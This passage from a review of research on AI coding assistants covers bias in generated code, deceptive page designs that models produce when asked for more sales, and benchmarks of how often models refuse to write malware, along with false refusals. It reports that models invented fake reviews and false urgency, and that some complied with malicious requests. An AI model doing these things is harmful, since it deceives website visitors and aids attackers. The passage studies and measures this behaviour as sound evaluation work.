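Two other studies had more success with instructions. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave five models 334 tasks about income, employment and health insurance. Listing the protected attributes and asking the model to avoid bias cut GPT-4's share of biased functions from 59.9% to 36.2%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 76.1% to 40.4%. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason about which fields the task needed and which it should avoid. This cut bias by sex from 78% to 5% in functions that predict income.

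Much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Rabbi and colleagues may come from the models the researchers used. In Huang and colleagues' tests, too, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning made GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of codechat-bison more biased. The share rose from 42.5% to 49.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 18.0% to 31.1% for codechat-bison. The big improvements came from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are stronger models.

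The wording of the prompt also matters. Adding "Please think step by step" to the prompt that listed the protected attributes didn't help GPT-4, whose share of biased functions rose slightly, from 36.2% to 40.7%. When the prompt also told it to work out which attributes might cause bias and leave them out, the share fell to 32.3%, and gender bias almost disappeared. This fits with the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that naming the protected attribute removed all the bias they could measure. Rabbi and colleagues asked for fairness only in general terms, without naming anything to leave out.

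The 10% threshold that Chen and colleagues use for calling a function biased also makes instructions look more effective. An instruction that weakened the influence of sex without removing it could pass their test but fail the stricter one that Rabbi and colleagues use.

Adding worked examples to the prompt had less predictable effects than adding instructions. When Huang and colleagues added two examples, GPT-4's share of biased functions rose to 68.6%, higher than with no instruction. They suspect that the longer prompt confused the model by mentioning protected attributes more often. Chen and colleagues got their most consistent results from examples that included written reasoning. But two of their three examples keep the protected attribute in the code and give it little or no influence, and the reasoning in one describes sex as "a weak signal". A model that copied this example could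 produce code that passes the 10% threshold but still treats some men and women differently.

### Repair guided by tests

A model can't remove bias that it doesn't detect. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo biased functions that it had generated and prompted it to find the bias. It identified only 19% of the functions with age bias and 39% of those with gender bias.

They therefore tested the functions much as Rabbi and colleagues did and told the model which attributes changed the results, so that it could rewrite the code. With this feedback and the most detailed instructions, the share of biased functions fell from 59.9% to 4.8% for GPT-4, from 76.1% to 0.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 42.5% to 10.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which instructions alone had hardly helped.

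In an earlier paper, *Bias Unveiled* (2024), the team behind the 343 tasks (Ling, Rabbi and colleagues) repeated the cycle three times with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of biased programs fell from 60.6% to 29.2%, then 15.4% and finally 8.8%. The programs also became better at using the fields relevant to the task.

Chen and colleagues divided the work among three agents. The first wrote the function, and a program measured how many people's results changed when the protected attribute was changed. The second agent used that figure to judge whether the function was biased, and the third revised it up to five times. The table shows the percentage of functions that were biased under this method and their others.

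| Prediction and protected attribute | No measure | Examples | Reasoning | Examples with reasoning | Test-guided agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 78 | 41 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Income, marital status | 93 | 79 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Income, age | 99 | 92 | 89 | 6 | 47 |
| Reoffending, age | 82 | 86 | 82 | 7 | 4 |

Age was the hardest bias to remove from the income functions, almost half of which were still biased by age after the agents had finished. Chen and colleagues think that models treat sex as protected almost everywhere but age only in some settings. The revising agent also had to keep any logic relevant to the task, and age could reasonably count as relevant to income.

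Tests can find only the differences they are designed to check. The first tests by Huang and colleagues missed 12 of 153 biases in codechat-bison's functions, partly because none of the invented people were over 65. A model could pass such tests by moving an age limit from 60 to 70. Adding more test values caught all 153 but increased the running time from 57 seconds to more than an hour. All three studies also measured success with the same kind of test that had guided the repairs, a weakness shared by much of the research on repairing security flaws.

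Repair can also change what the code does. Huang and colleagues compared ten functions with their repaired versions and found that three of the repaired versions no longer did the same job. Their list of protected attributes includes education and occupation, even for hiring. A hiring function can therefore get a perfect score only by ignoring the applicant's education, which few employers would want. Some of the drop in bias scores may come from removing sensible rules.

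### One task through the Fairness Monitor Agent

Test-guided repair needs runnable code and a set of tests. Rabbi and colleagues designed the Fairness Monitor Agent for code that has no such tests. It is a group of agents that read the code instead of running it, and developers can add it to an existing assistant.

The journalist function from the previous section, which rejected every transgender applicant and ignored communication skills, shows how it works. Rabbi and colleagues don't publish the agents' output for this task, but the design of the agents determines most of what would happen.

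Before the code is written, one agent turns the request into a list of requirements. A second agent sorts the data fields about the person into two groups. Major and communication skills are required, because the decision depends on them. Gender, religion and the other personal traits are restricted, so the code must not use them. Any field the task doesn't clearly need is restricted by default.

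The developer agent receives this list and writes the function. A reviewer first checks only whether the code works, and another agent repairs any faults. A fairness reviewer then compares the code with the list. If the developer agent has still produced the biased version, the fairness reviewer finds that it uses gender, which is restricted, and leaves out communication skills, which are required. The fairness reviewer reports the faulty line and suggests a fix but doesn't edit the code.

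Another agent rewrites the whole function, since patching single lines could leave broken code behind. The change might look like this:

```python
# before
return self.gender != "transgender" and self.major == "journalism"

# after
return self.major == "journalism" and self.communication_skills == "very_high"
```

The first reviewer then rechecks the new version in case the repair has broken something. The cycle ends when the fairness reviewer finds no more faults, or after three rounds.

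### How much the agent improved the code

On the 343 tasks, with GPT-3.5 Turbo in every role, the share of biased programs fell from 48.4% in the first draft to 28.0%, 21.9% and 16.9% after the first, second and third rounds. Rabbi and colleagues describe this 65.1% reduction as an improvement over a developer agent working alone. Correctness rose from 75.80% to 83.97% because the agents also added fields that the first draft had wrongly left out.

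The starting point for this reduction is unclear, because Rabbi and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the developer had already received the sorted list when it wrote the first draft. In their experiment with teams, a developer agent working alone produced biased code only 36.0% of the time, and the reduction from that rate would be 53%. They also conclude that preventing bias early works better than repairing it later. But if the developer did have the list, nearly half of its programs were still biased, and most of the measured improvement came from the repairs.

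The table compares the methods for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same tasks. The comparison is rough because the temperature and the number of programs per task varied.

| Method | Biased programs (%) | Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 60.6 | 66.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 72.7 | 62.6 |
| Fair persona with reasoning | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Team of agents, no fairness instruction | 24.5 | 78.0 |
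| Same team, every agent told to be fair | 31.1 | 78.0 |
| Test-guided repair, three rounds | 8.8 | 85.7 |
| Fairness Monitor Agent, three rounds | 16.9 | 84.0 |

Test-guided repair did better on both measures, but it had an advantage because its reports came from the same tests that produced the final score. The Fairness Monitor Agent worked without those tests, so its result is probably a better guide to what would happen with new code.

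"Correctness" here means only that the code uses the right fields. In the journalist task, communication skills can be either "high" or "very_high". A rule that accepted both levels would have no effect, yet it would score as well as the repaired function above.

### When a restricted field is needed

The strict default could remove personal traits that a program needs, such as the applicant's age in a function for driving licences. If the sorting agent overlooked the minimum age, the fairness reviewer would report any age check as a violation, and the repairing agent would delete it. Code for a cervical cancer screening programme could fail similarly if the agents treated sex as a restricted trait.

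Rabbi and colleagues chose this default deliberately. They argue that leaving out a necessary field causes an error that other agents can notice and repair, while a discriminatory rule may look as if it works. This is reasonable when the error is obvious, but a licence function without an age check would run normally and give sensible answers for most applicants. Even if another reviewer restored the check, the fairness reviewer would still be using the original list and could have the check removed again.

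How often this happens isn't known. The 343 tasks include 50 about licences and 60 about health, but Rabbi and colleagues don't give separate results for either group. The simplest remedy would be to show the developer both lists before writing any code. A person who knows what the program is for could correct a misplaced field in seconds.

The strict default could also catch a proxy that tests might miss, such as the postcode in a lending rule, because it restricts any field that the task doesn't clearly need. Nobody has tested whether this works in practice.

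### One model checking another

The same model wrote, sorted, reviewed and repaired the code, so the reviewer could easily share the developer's mistakes. This seems to have happened with employment status, where bias fell only from 22.2% to 16.6%. Bias by age fell from 28.0% to 3.5%, and bias by race, gender, religion, marital status and education fell below 1%. Going by these percentages, 58 programs were still biased at the end, 57 of them by employment status.

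Rabbi and colleagues think this is because employment and income go together in the real world, so the developer writes the rule and the reviewer accepts it. Both may have been right in some cases, since the benchmark has 51 tasks about training and benefits for employees, where it makes sense to check that the person has a job.

Their suggestion that this bias is too indirect to see in the code is harder to accept. Their tests change only the employment status field, so the result can change only if the program reads that field. If employment status was on the restricted list, an ordinary search for its name should have found it. Although deciding which fields a task needs takes judgment, checking whether the code uses a forbidden one mostly doesn't, so a simple program could do that check more cheaply and probably more reliably than the fairness reviewer.

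### The cost of checking

The Fairness Monitor Agent can call a model 15 times to produce one short function. That suits a coding agent better than inline suggestions, which, as Amazon Science points out, have to appear in a split second to be useful.

Running tests can be much faster. If the 57 seconds that Huang and colleagues report covers all 334 functions in that experiment, the basic tests took about a sixth of a second per function. The more thorough version took about 12 seconds. An assistant could run the quick tests on all code and the slower ones only on finished code, but it would first need a list of the attributes to protect.

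An assistant could also save time by checking only code that makes decisions about people. These experiments don't show how well it would recognise such code, because every task involved judging a person. Most code an assistant writes doesn't do that, and a fairness reviewer might raise false alarms about harmless code, such as a form that stores a patient's sex. The evidence for the Fairness Monitor Agent comes from a single run with GPT-3.5 Turbo, on functions that return only yes or no. A newer model might sort the fields much better, but it would also have to find them in projects with many files, where a decision about a person may depend on code in several places.

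## Deceptive web pages written on ordinary requests

Deceptive designs, also known as dark patterns, are interfaces that steer users against their own interest. Researchers have no test for a misleading web page as simple as checking a hiring function for bias by running it on two invented applicants.

A cancellation page can work this way. A customer who wants to end a membership clicks "Cancel" and sees a list of everything they will lose, a warning that today's price may never return, and a large "Keep my benefits" button above a small grey link for leaving. The page plays on fear of loss to keep people paying. A shop may also display "Only 2 left!" beside a shoe it has hundreds of, or tick the newsletter box at the checkout in advance. Ticking the box takes one word of HTML, the language that defines what a page contains:

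```html
<input type="checkbox" name="newsletter" checked>   <!-- signs up anyone who misses the box -->
<input type="checkbox" name="newsletter">           <!-- signs up only people who tick it -->
```

A security scanner would pass both lines. Deceptive design is also missing from the seven risks for which GitHub says it tests Copilot.

### Twenty pages for a shoe shop

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people with some knowledge of web development use ChatGPT to build pages for an invented shoe shop. Half made a product page, and the other half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each person then asked ChatGPT twice for changes that would increase sales or sign-ups. The researchers discarded sessions in which people named a specific design element or used words such as "force", so that ChatGPT made the design decisions.

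Six of the 20 first drafts contained a deceptive design. After the two further requests, all 20 pages did, with an average of five per page and a maximum of nine. The most common were discounts, visually dominant products or buttons, testimonials and limited-time offers. ChatGPT often explained the psychology behind its suggestions. In one session it proposed messages such as "Only a few left!" to "create a fear of missing out".

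ChatGPT gave only one warning in the 20 sessions, saying that a pre-ticked newsletter box needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions". It wrote false reviews without objection, although OpenAI's usage policies already forbade using its products to generate them.

Seventeen participants were satisfied with their pages, and only four raised a specific moral objection, for example to invented reviews or false urgency. The participants had no real customers, so they may have cared less than they would at work.

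The researchers also gave the prompts from five of the sessions to two other models. The final pages from Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had two to six deceptive designs. Those from Gemini 1.5 Flash had at most two, partly because the model sometimes described changes without making them. Claude gave one explicit warning about ethics and the law, alongside sign-up tactics it described as aggressive.

Krauß and colleagues think the models learned these designs from real shops. They cite *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), which surveyed 11,000 shopping sites and estimated that at least 11.1% used such designs. The survey also found companies selling deception as a service, for example through a plugin that advertised fake orders. But the training data can't be the whole explanation, since most of ChatGPT's first drafts had no deceptive designs, and it added them in response to requests for more sales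 or sign-ups.

### The 1,296 components of *Deception at Scale*

Twenty pages are too few to compare models or kinds of page, so Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran two larger studies in *Deception at Scale*. They generated 1,296 components, which are parts of a page such as a shopping cart or a search box. The first study produced 1,080 of these, six for each combination of 15 component types, four models and three versions of the system prompt.

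The models wrote only HTML and styling, without the JavaScript that a moving countdown would need. They also had to explain how each component looked and why, what would make it appear, and what users could do with it. Four interaction designers then compared the components and explanations with a published list of dark patterns. Three of them examined each component, and the researchers counted a pattern only if at least two had found it. The designers disagreed a lot at first, but after they refined the definitions, their agreement averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

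At least one deceptive design appeared in 55.8% of the components, and two or more appeared in 30.6%. The share with at least one was lowest for DeepSeek-V3, at 46.3%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta at 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.7%. Only the differences between DeepSeek-V3 and the Grok and Gemini models were statistically significant.

The type of component mattered far more than the model. All 72 banners advertising current deals contained a deceptive design, as did 95.8% of membership sign-ups and 81.9% of the components for cancelling a membership or creating an account. The rate was only 6.9% for order tracking, where a shop has little to gain from manipulating customers, and 5.6% for search panels.

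Nearly two-thirds of the 1,061 deceptive designs were "interface interference", the researchers' term for using a page's look or content to push users toward a choice. These included 226 uses of colour to encourage action and 114 cases of missing information, such as sign-up forms that didn't explain what would happen to the customer's data. Another 109 made visitors register or sign in to continue, and 47 used a sense of loss to influence them. The most extreme cancellation pages only let users pause their membership.

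Human designers seem to rely more on social pressure, urgency and similar tactics. These made up 91% of the deceptive designs in the 2019 survey of shopping sites, but only 14% of those in the generated components. The comparison is rough because the survey covered whole websites and had no explanations from their designers.

The three system prompts differed in whose interests they put first. One gave the model nine common business goals, such as maximising revenue and time on the site, which raised the share of components with a deceptive design from 52.5% to 68.3%. Another gave it seven rules in the user's interest, such as clear feedback and efficient tasks, but these lowered the share by only 5.8 percentage points, which could be chance. Chen, Shen and colleagues suggest that usability rules can even encourage manipulation. For example, a rule that calls for high visibility can lead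 to a sales banner in glaring colours.

### Human values in the system prompt

The second study tested whether better instructions could reduce the problem. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the models with the highest and lowest rates, and six types of component. The researchers tried three new additions to the system prompt. The first was a one-sentence instruction to avoid deceptive or manipulative design. The second gave six rules that defined deception, such as not hiding important information. The third didn't mention deception but listed 12 rules based on human values, which included protecting users' welfare and privacy, ensuring informed consent, supporting autonomy and helping users feel calm and in control.

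The table compares the 216 new components with matching ones from the first study. Each model wrote 36 components under each instruction.

| Addition to the system prompt | Deceptive components, Gemini | Deceptive components, DeepSeek | Both models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 17 | 54.2 |
| Usability rules | 19 | 22 | 56.9 |
| One sentence against deception | 17 | 18 | 48.6 |
| Definition of deception | 16 | 17 | 45.8 |
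| Human values | 11 | 17 | 38.9 |

The human values prompt did best, at 15.3 points below the baseline, but the differences between the five versions weren't statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). All of the improvement came from Gemini, whose count halved, while DeepSeek's didn't change. Gemini's drop would be statistically significant by itself, but choosing the better of two models after seeing the results weakens that evidence.

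The models' explanations suggest how the values helped. One model labelled a product's button "View Details" instead of "Buy Now" to ensure informed consent, and chose neutral colours and a less cluttered layout to keep users calm. The privacy rule may also have led models to explain what they would do with personal data.

With this prompt, 28 of the 72 components still had a deceptive design. Interface interference fell from 43 cases to 26, and forced actions from 15 to 6, but tactics based on social pressure, urgency or loss stayed at 11. The six types of component didn't include membership cancellation, so the study doesn't show whether the prompt would improve pages like the one described at the start of this section.

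A bigger gap is that the researchers never combined the values with business goals. A shop owner whose assistant has such a system prompt will still ask for more sales, and in the ChatGPT study that request turned mostly harmless first drafts into deceptive pages. The model might still follow the values, or it might give more weight to the owner's latest request.

The prompt still seems worth trying because it takes little effort. None of the three new instructions raised the overall rate, whereas general instructions to be fair made some models' code more biased. But the researchers didn't measure whether the components worked as well as before. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026), extra accessibility instructions led coding agents to build sites that were easier for disabled people to use but worked less well overall.

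### Removing deception from a finished page

An assistant could also write the page first and then correct any deceptive design in it. Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Detect, Just Correct*, tested this kind of correction with GPT-4o on 26 designs of their own, 22 of them deceptive and four fair. They intended it for a browser tool that would protect visitors, but a coding agent could make the same corrections before handing over its work.

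They gave GPT-4o each design's HTML with the request "Make that less manipulative", then repeated the request on each result for up to ten rounds. The results were best after three rounds, when GPT-4o had removed the manipulation completely in 45% of cases and partly in another 24%, but had broken the page in 16%.

Sometimes it replaced one deceptive design with another. It would delete text that shamed visitors for saying no, then grey out a button so that it looked disabled. It also invented a right to cancel a subscription at any time, changed a product's size from XXL to XL, and reversed the meaning of a confusingly worded choice. The invented right could do more harm than the original page if customers relied on it.

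A longer prompt with 12 rules worked much better. It removed the manipulation completely in 72% of cases and partly in 19%, and caused serious errors in only 3%. It made a fair design worse only once. However, Schäfer and colleagues wrote the rules after studying GPT-4o's mistakes on the same 26 designs, so the prompt might work less well on new designs.

They also left out patterns such as forced registration, which a browser tool often can't remove by rewriting the visible page. A coding agent would have an advantage because it can also change the rest of the program.

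### Where persuasion ends

Honest shops do some of the things these researchers count as deceptive. Krauß and colleagues count putting the shop's own shoe first on the page. Chen, Shen and colleagues count bright colours meant to encourage clicks. But a customer who sees a red "Buy" button still knows what it does. Colour accounts for about a fifth of the deceptive designs Chen, Shen and colleagues found. They don't report how many components were counted for colour alone, so it's unclear how far the 55.8% would fall if colour were excluded.

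Some of the deception may also come from the experiment's setup. The instructions required realistic text without general placeholders, so a model asked for a banner with current deals had to invent the deals. A limited-time offer is honest if it ends at the stated time. A sign-up form without a privacy notice might belong to a page that has one elsewhere. In 31 cases users couldn't go back or undo a choice, for example because a shopping cart had no way to remove items. That could be an oversight, but it would still trap customers.

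The models' explanations are another weak point. The researchers used them because a picture of a sign-up form doesn't show whether it will suddenly block a visitor trying to shop. But a model asked why it chose red will give a reason whether or not that reason influenced the design, and visitors never see the explanation.

On the other hand, mild manipulation can be effective. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) cites an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which subtle dark patterns made people more than twice as likely to sign up for a dubious service. The designers in *Deception at Scale* may also have missed some patterns, since the components had no JavaScript.

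Designs could instead be judged by testing whether they change visitors' choices. Researchers have done this with cookie banners, the notices that ask permission to track visitors. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) notes that many of these experiments had few participants, and that people have got used to clicking "accept". Such tests also can't show on their own that a design is deceptive, because an honest discount changes people's choices too.

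Treating some patterns as worse than others would avoid part of the dispute. Lin, in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting* (2026), proposes a severity score for tools that generate interfaces. A message that shames the user counts 1 point, hidden terms or forced registration count 3, and an item slipped into the shopping cart counts 5. If *f* is the number of patterns at each level and *s* is the points for that level, then

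severity score = sum of *f* × *s* over all levels.

By this measure, 20 shaming messages are as bad as four items secretly added to shoppers' carts. Not everyone would accept that, but the score would at least separate a pushy shop from one that tricks people out of their money. Lin plans to use it on 600 designs from tools such as Cursor and the interface generator v0, but has no results yet. The audit would be useful because the experiments on deceptive design described here all used general models from 2024 and 2025, not coding agents.

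### Whether to flag a pattern or leave it out

Krauß and colleagues want AI companies to treat deceptive design like scams or tax evasion. They even argue that models shouldn't know how to use psychology to influence people through an interface, though they acknowledge that this would also stop models from using that knowledge for good, for example to make a website more inclusive. Removing this knowledge would also be hard, since it appears in ordinary books on marketing and design.

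Chen, Shen and colleagues recommend putting human values in the system prompt by default and warning users about the riskiest components, with a checklist for each type. Limiting warnings to those components fits their results, since search panels would rarely need one. But developers might soon ignore a warning that appeared with every deal banner, much as Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. None of these studies tested whether warnings change what developers publish. Automatic warnings would also need a reliable detector, and Kocyigit's doctoral thesis on detecting dark patterns lists inconsistent labelling among the obstacles to building one.

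The better choice probably depends on whether the assistant needs information about the business. Without asking, it can leave a newsletter box unticked and give a cancellation page a plain "Cancel membership" button, and the developer can still change either one. It can't know whether a sale really ends on Sunday, so a short question makes more sense. For customer reviews and stock levels, it could insert clearly marked placeholders instead of inventing them. ChatGPT once came close to this when it advised a participant to adjust an invented review to reflect real customer feedback "if available".

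These measures would mainly help developers who don't intend to deceive anyone. When Krauß and colleagues asked ChatGPT outright to invent new kinds of deceptive design, it displayed a warning and then described eight.

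## How often assistants refuse to write malicious code

In tests that Anthropic published in 2026, its models refused between 77% and 96% of malicious tasks in Claude Code. In 2024, models refused only 29% of the requests in the first benchmark built to measure such refusals. Refusals have probably become more common since then, but these figures can't show by how much because the requests were different.

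### How a refusal test works

A refusal test needs a set of malicious requests, a model, and a judge that marks each answer as refused or complied. The judge is usually another language model, since reading thousands of answers by hand is slow. The result is the refusal rate:

refusal rate = refused answers / all answers × 100.

Whether a borderline answer counts as a refusal depends on the judge's instructions. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali and isn't about code, publishes its judge's instructions in full. Under them, an answer counts as a refusal if it contains only a safety warning, but as compliance if it has any substantive harmful content, even if the model held something back. By this rule, ChatGPT complied when it displayed a warning and then described eight new kinds of deceptive design.

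The judge marks empty or off-topic answers as unclear, and the refusal rate also depends on whether these are counted. If a model refuses 60 of 100 requests, complies with 30 and gives 10 unclear answers, it has refused 60% of all requests, or 67% of those it answered clearly.

Answers counted as "complied" can also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of coding agents, accounts for this by checking whether the agent complied, whether its code would carry out the attack, whether the code is valid and whether it runs. It is one of thirteen collections of malicious coding requests that Young and Moody reviewed in May 2026. When the request was in words alone, agents accepted 61% of the attacks on average, but only 27% resulted in a program that ran from start to finish. Fewer attacks may fail as models improve, since RedCode, another of the thirteen, found that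 more capable models such as GPT-4 wrote more effective harmful software.

### RMCBench

RMCBench, a 2024 benchmark, has 473 prompts covering 11 kinds of malicious code, including viruses, ransomware and phishing. Its developers tested 11 models, which refused 28.71% of the prompts on average. The models refused 40.36% of the prompts that described the code in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied existing code to continue or change.

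The overall refusal rate therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Going by these rates, about 60% of the prompts asked for code in words. With equal numbers of each kind, the same models would have refused about 26% of the prompts.

The difference may arise because a request in words usually has to say what the program is for, whereas unfinished code may show its purpose only indirectly. Developers may also have used mostly requests in words to train their models to refuse. The lower figure is more worrying for inline suggestions, which always continue existing code. However, RMCBench didn't test Copilot, and the models it tested are long out of date.

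### Thirteen collections without a common scale

Young and Moody searched for every public collection of prompts that tests whether models refuse to write malicious software. The thirteen they found were published between July 2023 and October 2025 and each contain between 100 and 12,662 prompts. They didn't calculate an average refusal rate because they thought nobody could interpret it.

Results from AdvBench, RMCBench, MalwareBench and CIRCLE, four of the thirteen, show why.

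| Collection | What the prompts ask for | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | Help with malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation | Nearly all, by models with safety training |
| RMCBench (2024) | Malicious code, in words or from existing code | 28.71% on average |
| MalwareBench (2025) | Malicious code, in 320 handwritten requests | 60.93% on average |
| CIRCLE (2025) | Code that uses up a computer's processor, memory or storage | 7.1% by OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.5% by its GPT-4.1 |

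A program that fills a computer's memory can be an attack or a legitimate stress test, so a low refusal rate on CIRCLE is less alarming than the same rate would be for ransomware. The collections also tested different models and marked the answers in different ways, so the last column alone doesn't show that models had become far more willing to help criminals by 2025.

Innoc2Scam-bench contains 1,559 ordinary-looking requests from developers, none of which states a malicious aim. The requests were selected because they had led models to put links to scam websites into the code. In further tests, between 12.7% and 43.8% of the answers contained malicious code, depending on the model. Refusal isn't the right response to these requests, because a developer who makes one has done nothing wrong and needs code without the scam link. The problem is more like insecure code than malware on request,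 and checking the links in the finished code would be a better remedy.

Young and Moody merged the thirteen collections' lists of malware types into 22 categories and found few requests about firmware (the software built into devices), hardware, internet-connected appliances, or the outside components that other programs rely on. A model with a high refusal rate may never have been tested on such requests.

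### Whether the judges agree

None of the thirteen collections came with a Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. Fleiss' kappa measures how far several judges agree beyond what chance would produce. If *P* is the share of pairs of judgments that match and *C* is the share that would match by chance, then

kappa = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose three judges mark a set of answers, half of their marks are "refused", and 90% of the pairs of marks on the same answer match. Chance alone would make 50% of the pairs match, so kappa is 0.8, which is good.

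To test how well AI models could judge responses in MalwareBench, three experts graded 300 answers on a four-level scale, from irrelevant to fully working malicious code. GPT-4o gave the same grade as the experts about 80% of the time, compared with 69% for Llama 3.3 70B and 67% for GPT-4o-mini. Merging the four levels into two raised GPT-4o's agreement to about 90%. The choice of judge and scale could therefore change the results reported for the same answers.

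Young and Moody recommend that future collections report at least kappa. This would help, but kappa is misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. If the three judges in the example had marked 95% of the answers as refused, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so kappa would be slightly below zero even though 90% of the pairs still matched. Since recent models refuse most malicious requests, tests of them should also report the plain rate of agreement.

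### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Many collections of test prompts mix requests for working programs with requests for information. "Write a keylogger" is a request for a program that records what someone types. "Explain how a keylogger works" is a request for knowledge that a student or defender may need, and that an attacker would still have to turn into a program. If a collection is split evenly between the two kinds, a model that refuses every request for code but answers every question has the same 50% refusal rate as a model that writes all the malware but refuses to explain any of it.

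*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) separates the two kinds of request using the majority label from five language models, which labelled 3,133 requests from four collections. The models' labels agreed well (kappa = 0.876). Young and Moody argue that assistants that refuse both kinds could harm teaching, research and defence, because security depends on people discussing weaknesses openly.

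In a follow-up, *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) extended the labelling to 6,675 requests from eight collections. They counted 4,748 requests for code and 1,923 for knowledge. One of the new judges couldn't label 123 of the requests because the service running it blocked them under its content policy.

Kappa fell to 0.767, although the share of requests on which all five judges agreed rose from 69.3% to 76.9%. In four of the collections, where more than 99% of the requests were for code, kappa was close to zero or slightly negative, even though the judges' average agreement ranged from 85% to 99%. Young and Moody therefore report both kappa and average agreement where kappa is unreliable.

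They also compared the new labels with the old ones and found that 94.45% of the original 3,133 matched. They present this as strong evidence for the distinction because, they write, the two panels had no judge in common, but their own lists include Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next on both. Because one of the five judges was the same, the match is slightly weaker evidence than they suggest, though still impressive. The labels also cover only what the requests ask for, so the match doesn't show that judges would agree on whether a model had refused them, which is the evidence missing from the thirteen collections.

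Whether a request is for knowledge or for code seems to affect how models respond. In their review, Young and Moody cite their own unpublished study, in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all the requests for knowledge but markedly fewer of the requests for code. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

If working malware is more dangerous than an explanation, models should refuse to write it more often than they refuse to explain it. The opposite may have happened because general safety training concentrates on harmful questions, while training on code rewards a model for finishing whatever program the user describes. RMCBench's results also fit this explanation, because the models it tested refused least often when the task looked most like everyday programming.

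However, the review gives only the range, so the typical gap could be near either end. Part of the gap may also come from the subject or familiarity of the requests. The 388 knowledge requests that Young and Moody prepared for the study all come from AdvBench, which covers fraud, weapons and disinformation as well as malware. Developers have had AdvBench since 2023 and may have trained their models on similar requests.

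### Malicious tasks in Claude Code

Tests of a model by itself may overstate how often a coding agent refuses. In JAWS-Bench, attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when the model worked as an agent as when it answered a plain prompt. Anthropic runs a refusal test inside Claude Code, with the agent's usual tools and system prompt.

The test has 61 malicious tasks that break Anthropic's usage policy, such as creating malware, writing code to flood a website with traffic, and developing software to monitor people without their consent. Another 61 tasks are sensitive but permitted, including dual-use requests such as testing a website for vulnerabilities or analysing the output of a penetration test. Anthropic runs each task ten times, for a total of 1,220 runs.

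Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 came out in June, the one for Claude Opus 5 in July, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of malicious tasks the model refused, followed by the percentage of permitted tasks it completed.

| Model | June | July | September |
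|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60 / 97.33 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.21 / 89.16 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.24 / 94.84 | 89.42 / 99.82 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25 / 99.64 | 90.25 / 99.64 | 90.7 / 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37 / 91.55 | 92.37 / 91.55 | 90.7 / 96.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 89.00 / 99.82 | 83.6 / 99.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 90.3 / 98.4 |

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the last row covers both. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

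The figures describe the models without the additional safeguards that Anthropic may apply in actual use, such as classifiers, rerouting and identity checks.

Comparing one month with another is risky. Between June and July, Opus 4.8's refusal rate fell by almost six points and its success rate on permitted tasks rose by five. Anthropic attributes such differences to "evaluation updates" but doesn't explain what it updated. The July figures for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 match the June ones to two decimal places, which suggests that Anthropic copied them and reran only Opus 4.8. If so, the July figures don't all come from the same version of the test. The figures for all three older models changed in September, so the September column is probably the safest for comparisons.

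In September, three of the four models refused between 90% and 91% of the malicious tasks. The differences among these three are too small to be meaningful, because a single task accounts for 1.6 points of the score. Opus 5 scored about seven points lower, which could be partly due to chance. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this test, but a rough calculation for a 90% refusal rate gives a margin of plus or minus 2.4 points if the ten runs of each task were independent, and 7.5 points if they always had the same result.

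A refusal rate of 90% is also ambiguous. The model might always carry out six of the 61 tasks, which would point to kinds of harm it doesn't detect. Or it might refuse each task nine times out of ten, which would mean it detects the harm but responds inconsistently. Results for individual tasks would show which is happening, but the cards give only averages. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it marks the answers in its account of the test.

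Other tests in the same cards rank the models differently. Anthropic gave them 112 harmful tasks involving general computer tools, such as collecting data on people without authorisation. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of these and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%. Anthropic's broader audit of behaviour also found that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A model's refusal rate depends on the kind of task, even when the same company does the testing, so the Claude Code figures don't show that Opus 5 is more permissive in general.

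### What a higher refusal rate costs

A model could refuse every malicious request by refusing everything, so its refusal rate means little without knowing how often it also refuses harmless requests. CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta published in 2024, introduced a "false refusal rate" to measure this, defined as the share of harmless security requests that a model declines because they resemble malicious ones.

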